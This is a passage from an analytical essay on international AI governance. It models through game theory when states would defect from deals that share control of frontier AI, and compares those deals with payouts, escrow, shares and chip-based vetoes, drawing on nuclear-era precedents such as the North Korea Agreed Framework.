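Nuclear history therefore probably understates the risk of sharing model weights. It is a better guide to vetoes and locks. Britain's veto did not give Moscow any bomb designs, and NATO allies could host American weapons for decades without learning the codes.

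## Whether more partners mean more possible defectors

The United States ended the wartime atomic partnership by shutting Britain out. In 1943, the British would have seemed the more likely defectors, because they were joining the larger American project and could leave with its secrets.

A deal to share control of frontier AI can break in three ways:

- a partner races in secret, using what it has learned from the leader;
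- a partner leaves openly and takes technology with it;
- the leader seizes the shared project and shuts its partners out.

The leader can defect however few partners it has, and it doesn't need to steal anything to do so, since the weights and data centres are probably already on its territory. People who argue that more partners mean more defectors usually count only the partners and leave out the leader.

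### When secret racing pays

Suppose a partner that races in secret gains G if nobody catches it in time, and loses L if somebody does, compared with keeping the deal. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G / (G + L).

With G = 3 and L = 1, the chance of detection must exceed 75%, so inspectors must miss fewer than a quarter of secret programmes. If access to the leader's AI doubles G to 6, the chance of detection must exceed 86%, and inspectors must miss fewer than a seventh.

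Sharing can also give the partner more to lose. If detection meant losing its vote and its use of the leader's AI, L might double as well, and the required chance of detection would fall back to 75%. Sharing adds to L mainly when the leader can take back what it shared. Use through an interface therefore adds to L, while model weights, which the leader can't take back, raise G and add little to L.

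The formula is needed only if a state gains by cheating undetected. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs behind the common view that it does. Two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. With these payoffs, the gain from undetected cheating (G) is 1, and the loss from being caught (L) is also 1 if detection leads both states to race, so inspectors need a better than even chance of catching a cheat.

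Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is bad even for the likely winner, who might lose control of the AI or provoke a preventive war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, G would be negative, and a state that trusted its partner would have no reason to cheat even if nobody was watching. But this depends on governments seeing the danger. A government that was confident it could control its AI would still expect racing alone to be worth 4.

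### How access changes the time available

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two AI powers, one of which is six months behind. If the leader stops advancing, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because most of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods and there is less to pick up as the gap closes.

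In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to the follower, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and cheating and being detected is worth 1.0. The follower therefore gains 0.7 (G) if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 (L) if it is detected, so a 32% chance of detection within the 12 months is enough to deter cheating. Inspectors could achieve that even if they would need 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

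Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, so it could catch up in 4.4 months. The same inspectors would have only a 13% chance of finding its programme in time, and the two countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That would cost more than the agreement is worth to them at the example's prices, but not at half those prices.

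The time available shrinks even if the leader shares nothing, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The original follower could catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year, or in 5.7 months if it started after two. In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, and they may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. Gan counts overtaking the paused leader as a victory, but in the simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first after the pause ends. Overtaking the leader would be a victory only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to coerce the leader.

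Joint work could make cheating easier to detect. A secret programme needs chips, electricity and good researchers, and if a partner moved its best engineers off joint work to staff one, it would have to explain their absence to the leader. For the follower with equal compute, monitoring would have to find a secret programme in under a year on average, instead of 31 months. Colleagues might notice one that quickly, although nobody has measured how much joint work helps. It would help most with a partner that rents compute in the leader's data centres, and least with one that has received chips or weights to use at home.

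Some deals might survive even if the leader cannot monitor the rival. In one version of Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing model, the rival can do research that the leader cannot see. The rival receives the leader's older discoveries whether or not it cheats, while secret research costs money and might cause an accident that exposes it. If the decisive breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating isn't worthwhile. In other cases the rival would cheat, and a leader that expected this would not offer the deal.

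### The flexHEG stability model

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model to ask whether states would keep an agreement built on flexHEG chips. Two major powers each choose whether to keep the agreement or secretly break it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 1. Once one side discovers that the other has broken the agreement, it abandons it too, and a race follows. With probability d, the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets 0.

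If the side that broke the agreement wins such a race with probability q, it can expect W × (1 − d) × q. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to suppose that W, the value of winning relative to the agreement, is at most 1.5 and that d, the risk of catastrophe, is at least 10%. At those values, the agreement is stable if q, a state's chance of winning if it cheats, is below 74%, or nearly three-to-one odds. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit on q falls to 56%, though a one in three risk of catastrophe would raise it again to 75%.

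Sharing control with a rival can increase q, the rival's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement. A rival that was far behind might have a q of 30%, and a copy of the leader's weights might raise that to 80%, which is over the limit.

The same inequality helps explain whether a leader would join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race would refuse, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it at those values. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more.

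How states enforce the agreement also affects q. If they only use the chips to check on each other, the victim of a breach can start racing as soon as it finds out, so q stays close to 50%. If the chips enforce shared rules, a state that secretly escapes those rules can race while everyone else is still bound by them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on checking to be more stable, although such an agreement could collapse into a very fast race because everyone would still have unrestricted chips.

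Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is simplistic. It gives losing the race the same value as a catastrophe, although most governments would presumably prefer foreign domination to extinction. Correcting this makes cheating more tempting. For example, if losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q drops from 74% to 68%. The model also treats every breach as total, but a real one might be a refused inspection that the parties could remedy with extra openness.

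Another limitation is that nobody in the model cheats once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state that was sure of winning could give up some of its lead to make its AI safer. They put this risk threshold at 1/W, which is 67% when W = 1.5, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W, which is 33%.

### Defection by the leader

Partners would notice a seizure by the leader at once, so the leader's decision would depend on whether they could respond effectively. With G = 3 and L = 1, the chance of an effective response would have to exceed 75% to deter the leader. Partners that had closed their own programmes and held no copy of the weights would have little to respond with. The transfers that make a partner more dangerous if it defects can therefore also make the leader less likely to defect.

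The leader can also cheat by secretly training better models than it admits to. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that time also shrinks as the leader adds chips, the agreement may last only 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

Stafford and Trager examine a deal in which the rival cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader can't credibly promise to share something after every discovery, so it shares at fixed intervals. If the leader runs out of things the rival doesn't already know, it misses a scheduled transfer. The rival cannot tell whether this is bad luck or cheating, so the deal can collapse even if both sides are honest.

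Paying in money doesn't take the leader off the list of possible defectors either, since it could stop paying.

### More teams in the race

The best-known formal argument that more participants mean more danger is about competing teams, not partners in a shared project. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, so e measures hostility between teams.

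Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the hostility between teams. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more hostility therefore both reduce safety.

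The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capability matters much more than recklessness (μ = 6, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

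Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and sharing technology to reduce the danger. In their model, the race has one fewer team when a rival joins the leader's project instead of competing with it. But if a leader shared its weights with four states that could not otherwise have competed, and all four then left the project to compete, the race would have five teams.

A shared project would also show each side what the other can do, which looks dangerous in the table. However, the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, constant racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither firm would gain by changing course alone.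 If the danger is high, a policy of pausing for safety is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can be an equilibrium.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its competitor reacts. Knowing about a rival's progress is therefore useful to parties that can still respond to it. Fudenberg and Koh model companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

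Later work supports the concern about the number of competitors. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed.

### When helping a laggard makes the race more dangerous

If a deal collapses after the leader has shared technology, the rival returns to the race closer to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when that is dangerous. In their model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology. At each stage they can wait, use a weaker version they understand well, or use the strongest version they can build. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

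A state that is far behind usually waits, because it has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. With some help, it may become capable enough to gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand. With enough help to catch up, it could get the same performance more safely and might become cautious again. An uneven race is more dangerous than a close one when the two states' hostility, multiplied by how well the trailing state's older technology works, is high. When that product is lower, the close race is more dangerous, unless the product is so low that neither state takes any risk.

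Partial help to a hostile state well behind the frontier therefore looks especially dangerous, since it could lead a state that would have stayed out of the race to join it and take risks to win. China's developers are already close enough to compete, so helping them catch up might not increase the risk, and might even reduce it. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as general advice to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better. They also suspect that additional competitors would increase the risk.

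Even sharing safety research can raise the risk of disaster. In one example of a race between two states with low hostility, both avoid using their strongest technology if each attempt has a 25% chance of causing a disaster. If better safety research cuts that chance to 15%, they use it at every stage of the race, and the overall risk goes up. This happens less readily between hostile states, which are already more willing to use dangerous technology.

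In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. This is only weak evidence about how governments would act, since they have advisers and far more at stake.

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* assumes that both states learn at the same fixed average rate, which fits some AI races better than others. If better AI speeds up AI research, a leader could pull away so fast that modest help would never make the laggard a serious competitor.

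### Who would have raced anyway

A government with its own frontier AI programme is already a competitor, so sharing control with it may strengthen a competitor but doesn't add one. Sharing control with a state that has few chips and no experienced developers could add one, because that state can compete only with what the leader gives it.

Suppose a rival would certainly race without a deal and has a 20% chance of breaking one. The deal then cuts the chance of a race from 100% to 20%. Now suppose the leader also admits four states that could not have competed, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving with enough technology to race. The chance that at least one partner races rises to 35%, although admitting the four states removed no competitor. Even if every partner means well, the most optimistic one may break away believing that it is helping everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's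 curse.

The leader may still have reasons to admit them. They might supply chips, help with inspections, or vote in disputes between the leader and the rival. But those jobs don't require a copy of the weights or training in how to build a frontier model.

If a rival is already competing, the objection depends on how much stronger sharing would make it. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 10% in an ordinary race and 4% while a control-sharing deal holds. If the rival has a 20% chance of breaking the deal, sharing control is safer than no deal unless the race after a breach carries a risk above 34%. A payout equally likely to hold would be safer than sharing control, because a rival that took the money and restarted its programme would race without the leader's technology. Sharing control would be safer than a payout only if the rival were much less likely to break a deal that gave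 it a say than one that only paid it.

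## Whether payouts avoid these risks

Payouts do not give recipients model weights, knowledge of how to train a model, or a veto, so they avoid the risks that come from sharing those things.

Compensation also changes the payoffs in an AI race, at least if it arrives and the rival wants what it can buy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which both sides deploy AI, even though they expect to be worse off, because each fears the other will go first. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to help in such a race because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

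### What a rival can buy

The leader cannot easily control how a rival spends its money. If the leader pays $10 billion for hospitals, the rival can use it for hospitals it was going to build anyway and spend the $10 billion it had budgeted for them on chips.

How much danger a payout adds depends partly on how rich the rival already is. Assuming, for illustration, that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the building and network, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion. A payout of that size could turn a small developer into a serious competitor. It would matter less to the Chinese government, which can find $4 billion without help and faces export controls that limit what it could buy with more. Payouts are therefore least dangerous when they go to rivals that are already rich, but those rivals also have the least reason to accept them.

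Researchers are harder to control than chips. A rival that has stopped training frontier models could use its payout to keep its best team together on ordinary AI work, ready to restart. Inspectors would struggle to object, because the team would be doing much the same work whether or not the rival planned to restart.

### Why the rival may not believe the promise

The commitment problem comes from the study of war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war destroys things both sides value, some peaceful division should leave both better off. One reason they may fight anyway is that a state whose power is growing cannot commit to respecting the division later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything.

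Suppose a leader and a rival divide an income of 100 a year for five years. A war now would cost each of them 10 and give the winner all 500. With even odds, each can expect 0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240 from fighting. An equal split would give each of them 250, so both prefer peace.

Next year, however, new technology will cut the rival's chance of winning to 10%. Fighting will then be worth only 0.1 × 400 − 10 = 30 to the rival, and the leader will offer no more than that for the remaining four years. Even if the leader gives up all of this year's income, the rival can expect only 100 + 30 = 130 by waiting, so it does better to fight now. If its chance of winning fell only to 40%, waiting could be worth as much as 100 + 150 = 250, and the two could again agree.

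AI could produce the larger kind of shift. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could both gain from a binding agreement made in advance, because each would value a guaranteed 20% of power and resources more than a 20% chance of everything. Once one country has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that country no longer has an incentive to share.

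Early payments are weak evidence that the leader will make the later ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A leader that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would also willingly pay now to keep them quiet until it was strong enough. It might even pay more than an honest leader would, because it has more to gain from keeping them quiet.

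A leader's intentions can also change, because governments change and power may alter the people who hold it. Patell and Guest still think a rival might accept a promise that it only half believes, if it doubts that the leader will ever get a decisive advantage or expects any such advantage to be temporary.

### Instalments, lump sums and shared technology

Stafford and Trager found that a leader may be unable to make a credible promise to keep paying. A plan to pay in instalments can then collapse, as a four-year example shows. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a race starts at 20% and falls by five percentage points for each year it sits out. The leader has promised to pay at the end of every year.

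1. By the end of the fourth year the rival can no longer win, so the leader keeps its money.
2. The rival foresees this. At the start of the fourth year it still has a 5% chance of winning and can expect nothing for waiting, so it races.
3. The leader foresees that race, and sees no point in paying at the end of the third year for restraint that is about to end anyway.
4. The rival therefore races in the third year, and by the same reasoning in the second and the first.

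A lump sum instead tempts the rival to break the deal. In the earlier example, racing was worth 18 to the rival, so if it accepts 22 to stay out and then races anyway, it can expect 40.

Instalments can still work if the two sides do not know when the rival will become harmless. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a breakthrough that makes the rival harmless, and that racing is worth 18 to the rival until then. Instalments of 2.5, paid at the start of each year until the breakthrough, add up to 25 on average. After receiving the first, the rival can expect another 22.5 if it keeps the deal, which is more than the 18 it would expect from racing. The leader also gains, because it expects 98 − 25 = 73 from the deal and only 72 from racing.

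With a 40% chance of a breakthrough each year, the leader would have to pay 10 a year to pay the same total on average. After the first instalment, the rival could expect only another 15, so it would race. Payouts are therefore less reliable when AI is advancing quickly, which is also when the leader most wants the rival to stop.

Sharing technology avoids the collapse, because if the leader passes on enough of its older discoveries to hold the rival's chance at 20%, the leader can never safely stop paying. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that the threat of racing later can keep both sides slow now, but only a party that can still race can make that threat.

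The earlier figures also show why a deal may be possible only when the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small, as in Stafford and Trager's model. Suppose the leader offers a fixed package of technology that lowers its own payoff by 20 and is worth 20 to the rival. If the rival's chance of winning a race is q, it expects 90q from racing, so it accepts the package only if q is below about 22%. A rival closer to the leader would rather try to win. The leader expects 90 × (1 − q) from racing and 78 from the deal, so it makes the offer only if q is above about 13%. A weaker rival isn't enough of a threat to justify sharing the technology. The leader could shift these limits by changing the package.

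Nobody knows whether China is within that range. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that US models are about seven months ahead of China's, but there is no accepted way to convert a lead in months into a probability of winning. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model, in which countries divide their resources between weapons and production. In this model too, a leader that is far ahead may have reason to block transfers, especially if the other country would make poor use of the technology.

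### North Korea's freeze

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, one of the closest parallels to a payout for giving up a dangerous technology. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, a plant for extracting it, and two larger reactors under construction. The United States offered North Korea fuel and safer reactors in return for halting this program, but did not offer it any say over American weapons.

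| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme | It kept the freeze for eight years, under international inspection |
| North Korea would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later accept full inspections | It never accepted full inspections, and announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| The United States would supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year | Deliveries often came late, and stopped at the end of 2002 |
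| The United States would arrange two light-water reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings in August 2002, and the project ended in 2006 |
| Both sides would reduce trade barriers within three months and move towards normal relations | Washington took small steps in 1995 and eased sanctions substantially only in 2000 |

The choice of fuel limited the problem of diversion, because heavy fuel oil can be burned in power stations but not in tanks or aircraft. Light-water reactors are also a less convenient source of plutonium for weapons than the reactors North Korea was building.

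In November 1994, weeks after the signing, the Republicans won both houses of Congress. Many of them disliked the deal and resisted paying for the oil. South Korea and Japan had agreed to bear most of the cost of the reactors, but the project ran years late. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly obtained enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network, which gave it a second route to a bomb.

American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and early in 2003 it restarted the reactor. It then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods stored since 1994. Each government accused the other of breaking the deal first. The enrichment work violated a 1992 agreement with South Korea, which North Korea had committed to implement under the framework. But by 2002 the United States was also far behind on its promises.

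The payments still substantially limited North Korea's plutonium production. The country never finished the two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. When it tested its first bomb in 2006, it had much less plutonium than it might otherwise have had.

North Korea's ability to restart its nuclear program should have given the United States a continuing reason to pay. It may have kept the oil coming, but it did not get the reactors built on time or relations normalized. The framework also left the most valuable promises until last, so each side had years to doubt the other and prepare for failure.

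### Racing for a better price

The payout a rival would accept to hold back depends on how well it would do without a deal. In the earlier example, a rival with a 20% chance of winning would accept no less than 18. If it first sprinted to raise its chance to 30%, it could hold out for 27. It would therefore gain from any such sprint that cost less than 9, even if it never meant to finish the race, and the sprint would put the world in extra danger while it lasted. Other countries might then start their own programmes in the hope of a similar offer.

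Something like this happened in carbon markets. Some chemical plants in Russia could earn credits by destroying greenhouse gases they produced as waste. In *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that the plants increased their waste gas production to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by doing so.

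How much a payout encourages racing depends on whether it rises with the recipient's rank. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing companies that pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. In the main case, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. This falls to 69% if the technology is less dangerous, and both percentages are lower if the companies already bear the full risk they create.

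The model contains no payouts, but it can inform their design. A payment that rises with a company's position in the race gives companies another reason to race, while a payment that is the same whoever finishes first would make winning matter less.

The leader could discourage a sprint by basing the payout on the chips a rival had installed before anyone knew about the offer. It could also announce that no other country will qualify. Neither rule is entirely believable, because a leader frightened enough to pay one dangerous newcomer will probably pay the next one too.

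### Theft and sabotage

A payout leaves the leader's project running, and the rival may fear the project itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state that bids aggressively for sole control of AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the effort. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman also expect states to see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their existence that justifies espionage and military intervention.

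Money is poor compensation for a threat of that kind. Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory between 1994 and 1996. In return, Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations and promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The fuel did not protect Ukraine's territory when Russia broke that promise and seized Crimea in 2014.

A rival might also steal the leader's weights as insurance against the payments stopping. It could store them unused, and inspectors looking for large training runs would find nothing. This is a realistic possibility, given how vulnerable the main American developers are to skilled state hackers. The theft would give the rival the leader's model, which paying in money was supposed to prevent.

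A payout can give the rival something to lose. If the rival owns 10% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, an attack that cuts the company's value by 30% would cost the rival $30 billion. That loss might discourage minor sabotage, but it probably wouldn't stop a government that feared for its survival, since China's official defence budget alone is several times that amount.

The rival's ability to sabotage the leader's data centres could make a payout more reliable, because the leader would have reason to keep paying for as long as the data centres were vulnerable. But the leader would also have reason to protect them, and the rival would see its leverage shrinking. Each side might also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack.

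### Prepayment and escrow

Paying in advance works better when the leader pays for something the rival can't easily undo. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian warheads, which Russia diluted into fuel for power stations. Russia delivered the fuel in stages and the United States paid for each shipment, so neither government had to trust the other very far. Russia received about $17 billion in all, and the deal ended on schedule in 2013 despite several disputes over price.

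A leader could buy a rival's AI chips in the same way, but the rival could make or smuggle in replacements and would keep its trained engineers. Russia also kept thousands of warheads, so the uranium deal does not show that a state would sell its last means of competing.

Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides keep their promises, can work between enemies. In January 1981 the Bank of England held almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets in an account for Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank began to release the money, much of which went to repay Iran's foreign loans. That exchange depended on a single event that everyone could see, but no single event would complete a promise not to develop frontier AI.

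Patell and Guest point out that a leader could behave well until it got its deposit back, then break its promise the next day. They suggest returning the deposit long after the leader reaches some stage of AI development, so that others have time to catch up or negotiate. The leader might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to attack the holder and the rival at the same time.

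A harder problem is that the deposit can become too small as AI revenue grows. Suppose the leader promises the rival a tenth of its AI revenue and puts $50 billion in escrow. If that revenue is $100 billion a year, the deposit is worth five years of payments. If it grows to $5 trillion, the promise costs $500 billion a year, and the leader could make up for losing the deposit by withholding payments for about five weeks. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or making it in things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

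A rival would also have to find somewhere safe to keep the money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Much of it was in Belgium, which was not fighting in the war. China will have noticed that keeping reserves in a seemingly neutral country did not protect them once Russia became an enemy of the West.

### Assets that the rival could seize

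The leader could instead place a valuable asset somewhere it cannot protect. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country the United States has little control over. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

If the rival hosted the chips, it would hold the collateral directly and could enforce the deal without help. But seizing the chips would give it a working data centre and perhaps any weights stored there, so it might be tempted to invent a violation. Hosting them in a third country would be safer for the leader, though the rival would then have to trust that country to act against the United States.

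The parties could avoid transferring chips by giving the rival a way to disable them remotely. That would make the payout more credible, but it would also give the rival a halt right, so the deal would no longer be a pure payout.

### Shares instead of promises

Shares have an advantage over a fixed deposit because their value grows with the company. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world invest in the companies that build AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). Rival powers could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host government would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreigners to sell.

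Bostrom hopes this would give powerful people everywhere a reason to defend the companies' property rights and give rival states an alternative to hostility. He also wants data centres in several countries, partly so that the hosts could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

The proposal gives investors votes as well as profits, but the votes can be very unequal. In Bostrom's example, three classes of shares carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If a company had 900 million one-vote shares, 90 million ten-vote shares and 10 million 1,000-vote shares, a country with 200 million one-vote shares would receive 20% of the profits and cast 1.7% of the votes.

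Critics doubt that governments would respect such property rights. The Chinese government limits foreign investment and tightly controls domestic companies, and even the United States might be unable to make a convincing promise. Bostrom replies that this affects whether anyone will adopt the model, not whether it is desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows that investors still trust American commitments. The reply is less persuasive when the shares are meant as a payout, since a rival gains little from a payout it expects to lose. Bond buyers also mostly expect ordinary times, whereas a losing rival has to worry about a crisis like the one in which Russia lost access to its reserves.

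Other critics say the model does too little about misuse and rogue AI, and does not lead towards a pause. Bostrom answers that governments could add rules for most of these problems, though a pause would fit better under a different proposal. A deal that asks the rival to stop would therefore need more than a sale of shares, because buying them doesn't oblige the rival to stop. Foreign owners would also profit from faster development and might oppose a costly halt.

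Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model rewards company leaders and early investors for increasing the danger to humanity. Bostrom replies that governments do not now tax people for increasing that danger, and that it might be a mistake to punish them financially and retroactively for following existing incentives. He accepts higher taxes, but not rates close to 100%.

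Anthropic's preliminary IPO filing of 26 October 2026 shows how little control a public shareholder can have. The filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Under the proposed terms, each public share carries one vote, but seven people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, hold 50.1% of the voting power through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). That majority applies to general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

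A government that bought a fifth of the votes the founders don't control would have just under 10% of the total. It could share in the company's growth, but it couldn't outvote the founders, choose most of the directors or order a halt to a training run. In practice, such a stake would be very close to a payout and carry almost none of the risks of shared control.

The rival's shares would also depend heavily on the US government, which can review foreign investments on security grounds and force their sale. In 2019 it told a Chinese company, Beijing Kunlun Tech, to sell the dating app Grindr, and the company sold it the following year for about $600 million. A forced sale at a fair price would return the rival's money but end its claim on future growth, perhaps just before the shares became most valuable. The rival could rely on the shares only if it trusted a US promise not to force a sale.

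## How much stability a real say buys

A rival that takes money or shares still has no way to stop the leader from using AI against it. The case for giving the rival a say runs in three steps:

1. A veto or a halt right lets the rival block uses of the leader's AI that threaten it.
2. The rival then has less reason to race, to steal the leader's weights or to attack its data centres.
3. The leader has less to fear from the rival, so it can take longer over safety work.

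The second step matters most if the rival would otherwise attack. Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might attack even a nuclear-armed leader. It could hope to limit the fighting, perhaps to cyberattacks or conventional weapons, because neither side would want a nuclear war. It would also have to act before the leader finished its project, since an attack might be hopeless afterwards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also warns that countries outside the first AGI project might steal its weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes if they expected the project to end up ruling the world.

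A say can change a rival's decision to attack even if it isn't completely reliable. Suppose the rival values keeping its independence at 100 and losing it at 0, and values an attack at 60 after accounting for the risks of failure and a wider war. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will use AI to subjugate it, waiting is worth only 50, so it attacks. A veto that blocked a quarter of such attempts would cut the danger to 37.5% and raise the value of waiting to 62.5, so the rival would wait. But if the rival had put the danger at 80%, the veto would have to block more than half of the attempts to make waiting the better choice.

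The third step is less certain, because a leader with more time may use it to extend its lead. A rival with a veto over the next training run, unlike one with only a payout, could refuse consent until it had seen the safety tests.

### A check on the leader

A second party might also stop a leader that was reckless or wanted too much power. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to dominate other countries would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. Forethought argues that this danger is smaller if several governments have some real control over the project, because the others can resist if one becomes more authoritarian.

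That argument mainly supports giving allies a say. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies and is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. It would instead offer those countries large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

A rival's motives would also be mixed. China's government has strong reasons to stop an American president from using AI against China, but it has much less interest in protecting American voters. It might tolerate a seizure of power in Washington in return for concessions abroad. China would be a more dependable check on recklessness, because an AI that escaped its developer's control could harm both countries.

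### Vetoes as leverage

Aarne and Petrie describe how states could give each other vetoes through flexHEG chips. In the simplest version, each bloc can disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding the licences the chips need to run. A narrower veto might cover only training runs that go beyond existing models, or much larger deployments of current ones, but it would be harder to build.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use these vetoes regularly. The vetoes are meant to let a state that is falling behind press the leader to slow down or share technology. They compare the result to the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. Withholding a licence is a milder threat because it destroys nothing, and the leader can restart its chips once the two sides settle.

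Giving the rival too much leverage would prevent a deal, just as giving it too little would. In the opening example, a leader freed from the race could expect 98, and both sides gained from any deal that gave the rival between 18 and 26. Suppose the rival has closed its own programme, and that using its veto would reduce the leader's payoff by L and leave its own unchanged. If they split the difference, the leader gives the rival concessions worth L/2 to keep the veto unused. This is between 18 and 26 only if L is between 36 and 52, or about 37% to 53% of the 98.

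A switch that could shut down everything would be worth 49 to the rival and leave the leader with 49. The leader would not sign, because it could expect 72 from racing. A veto that could hold up only a tenth of the AI's value would be worth about 5 to the rival, which would then prefer to race. The parties could narrow a switch that was too powerful, or add money to a veto that was too weak. If the leader could switch off the rival's chips in return, the rival's leverage would also depend on how badly it needed those chips.

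### Balance of power or sovereignty

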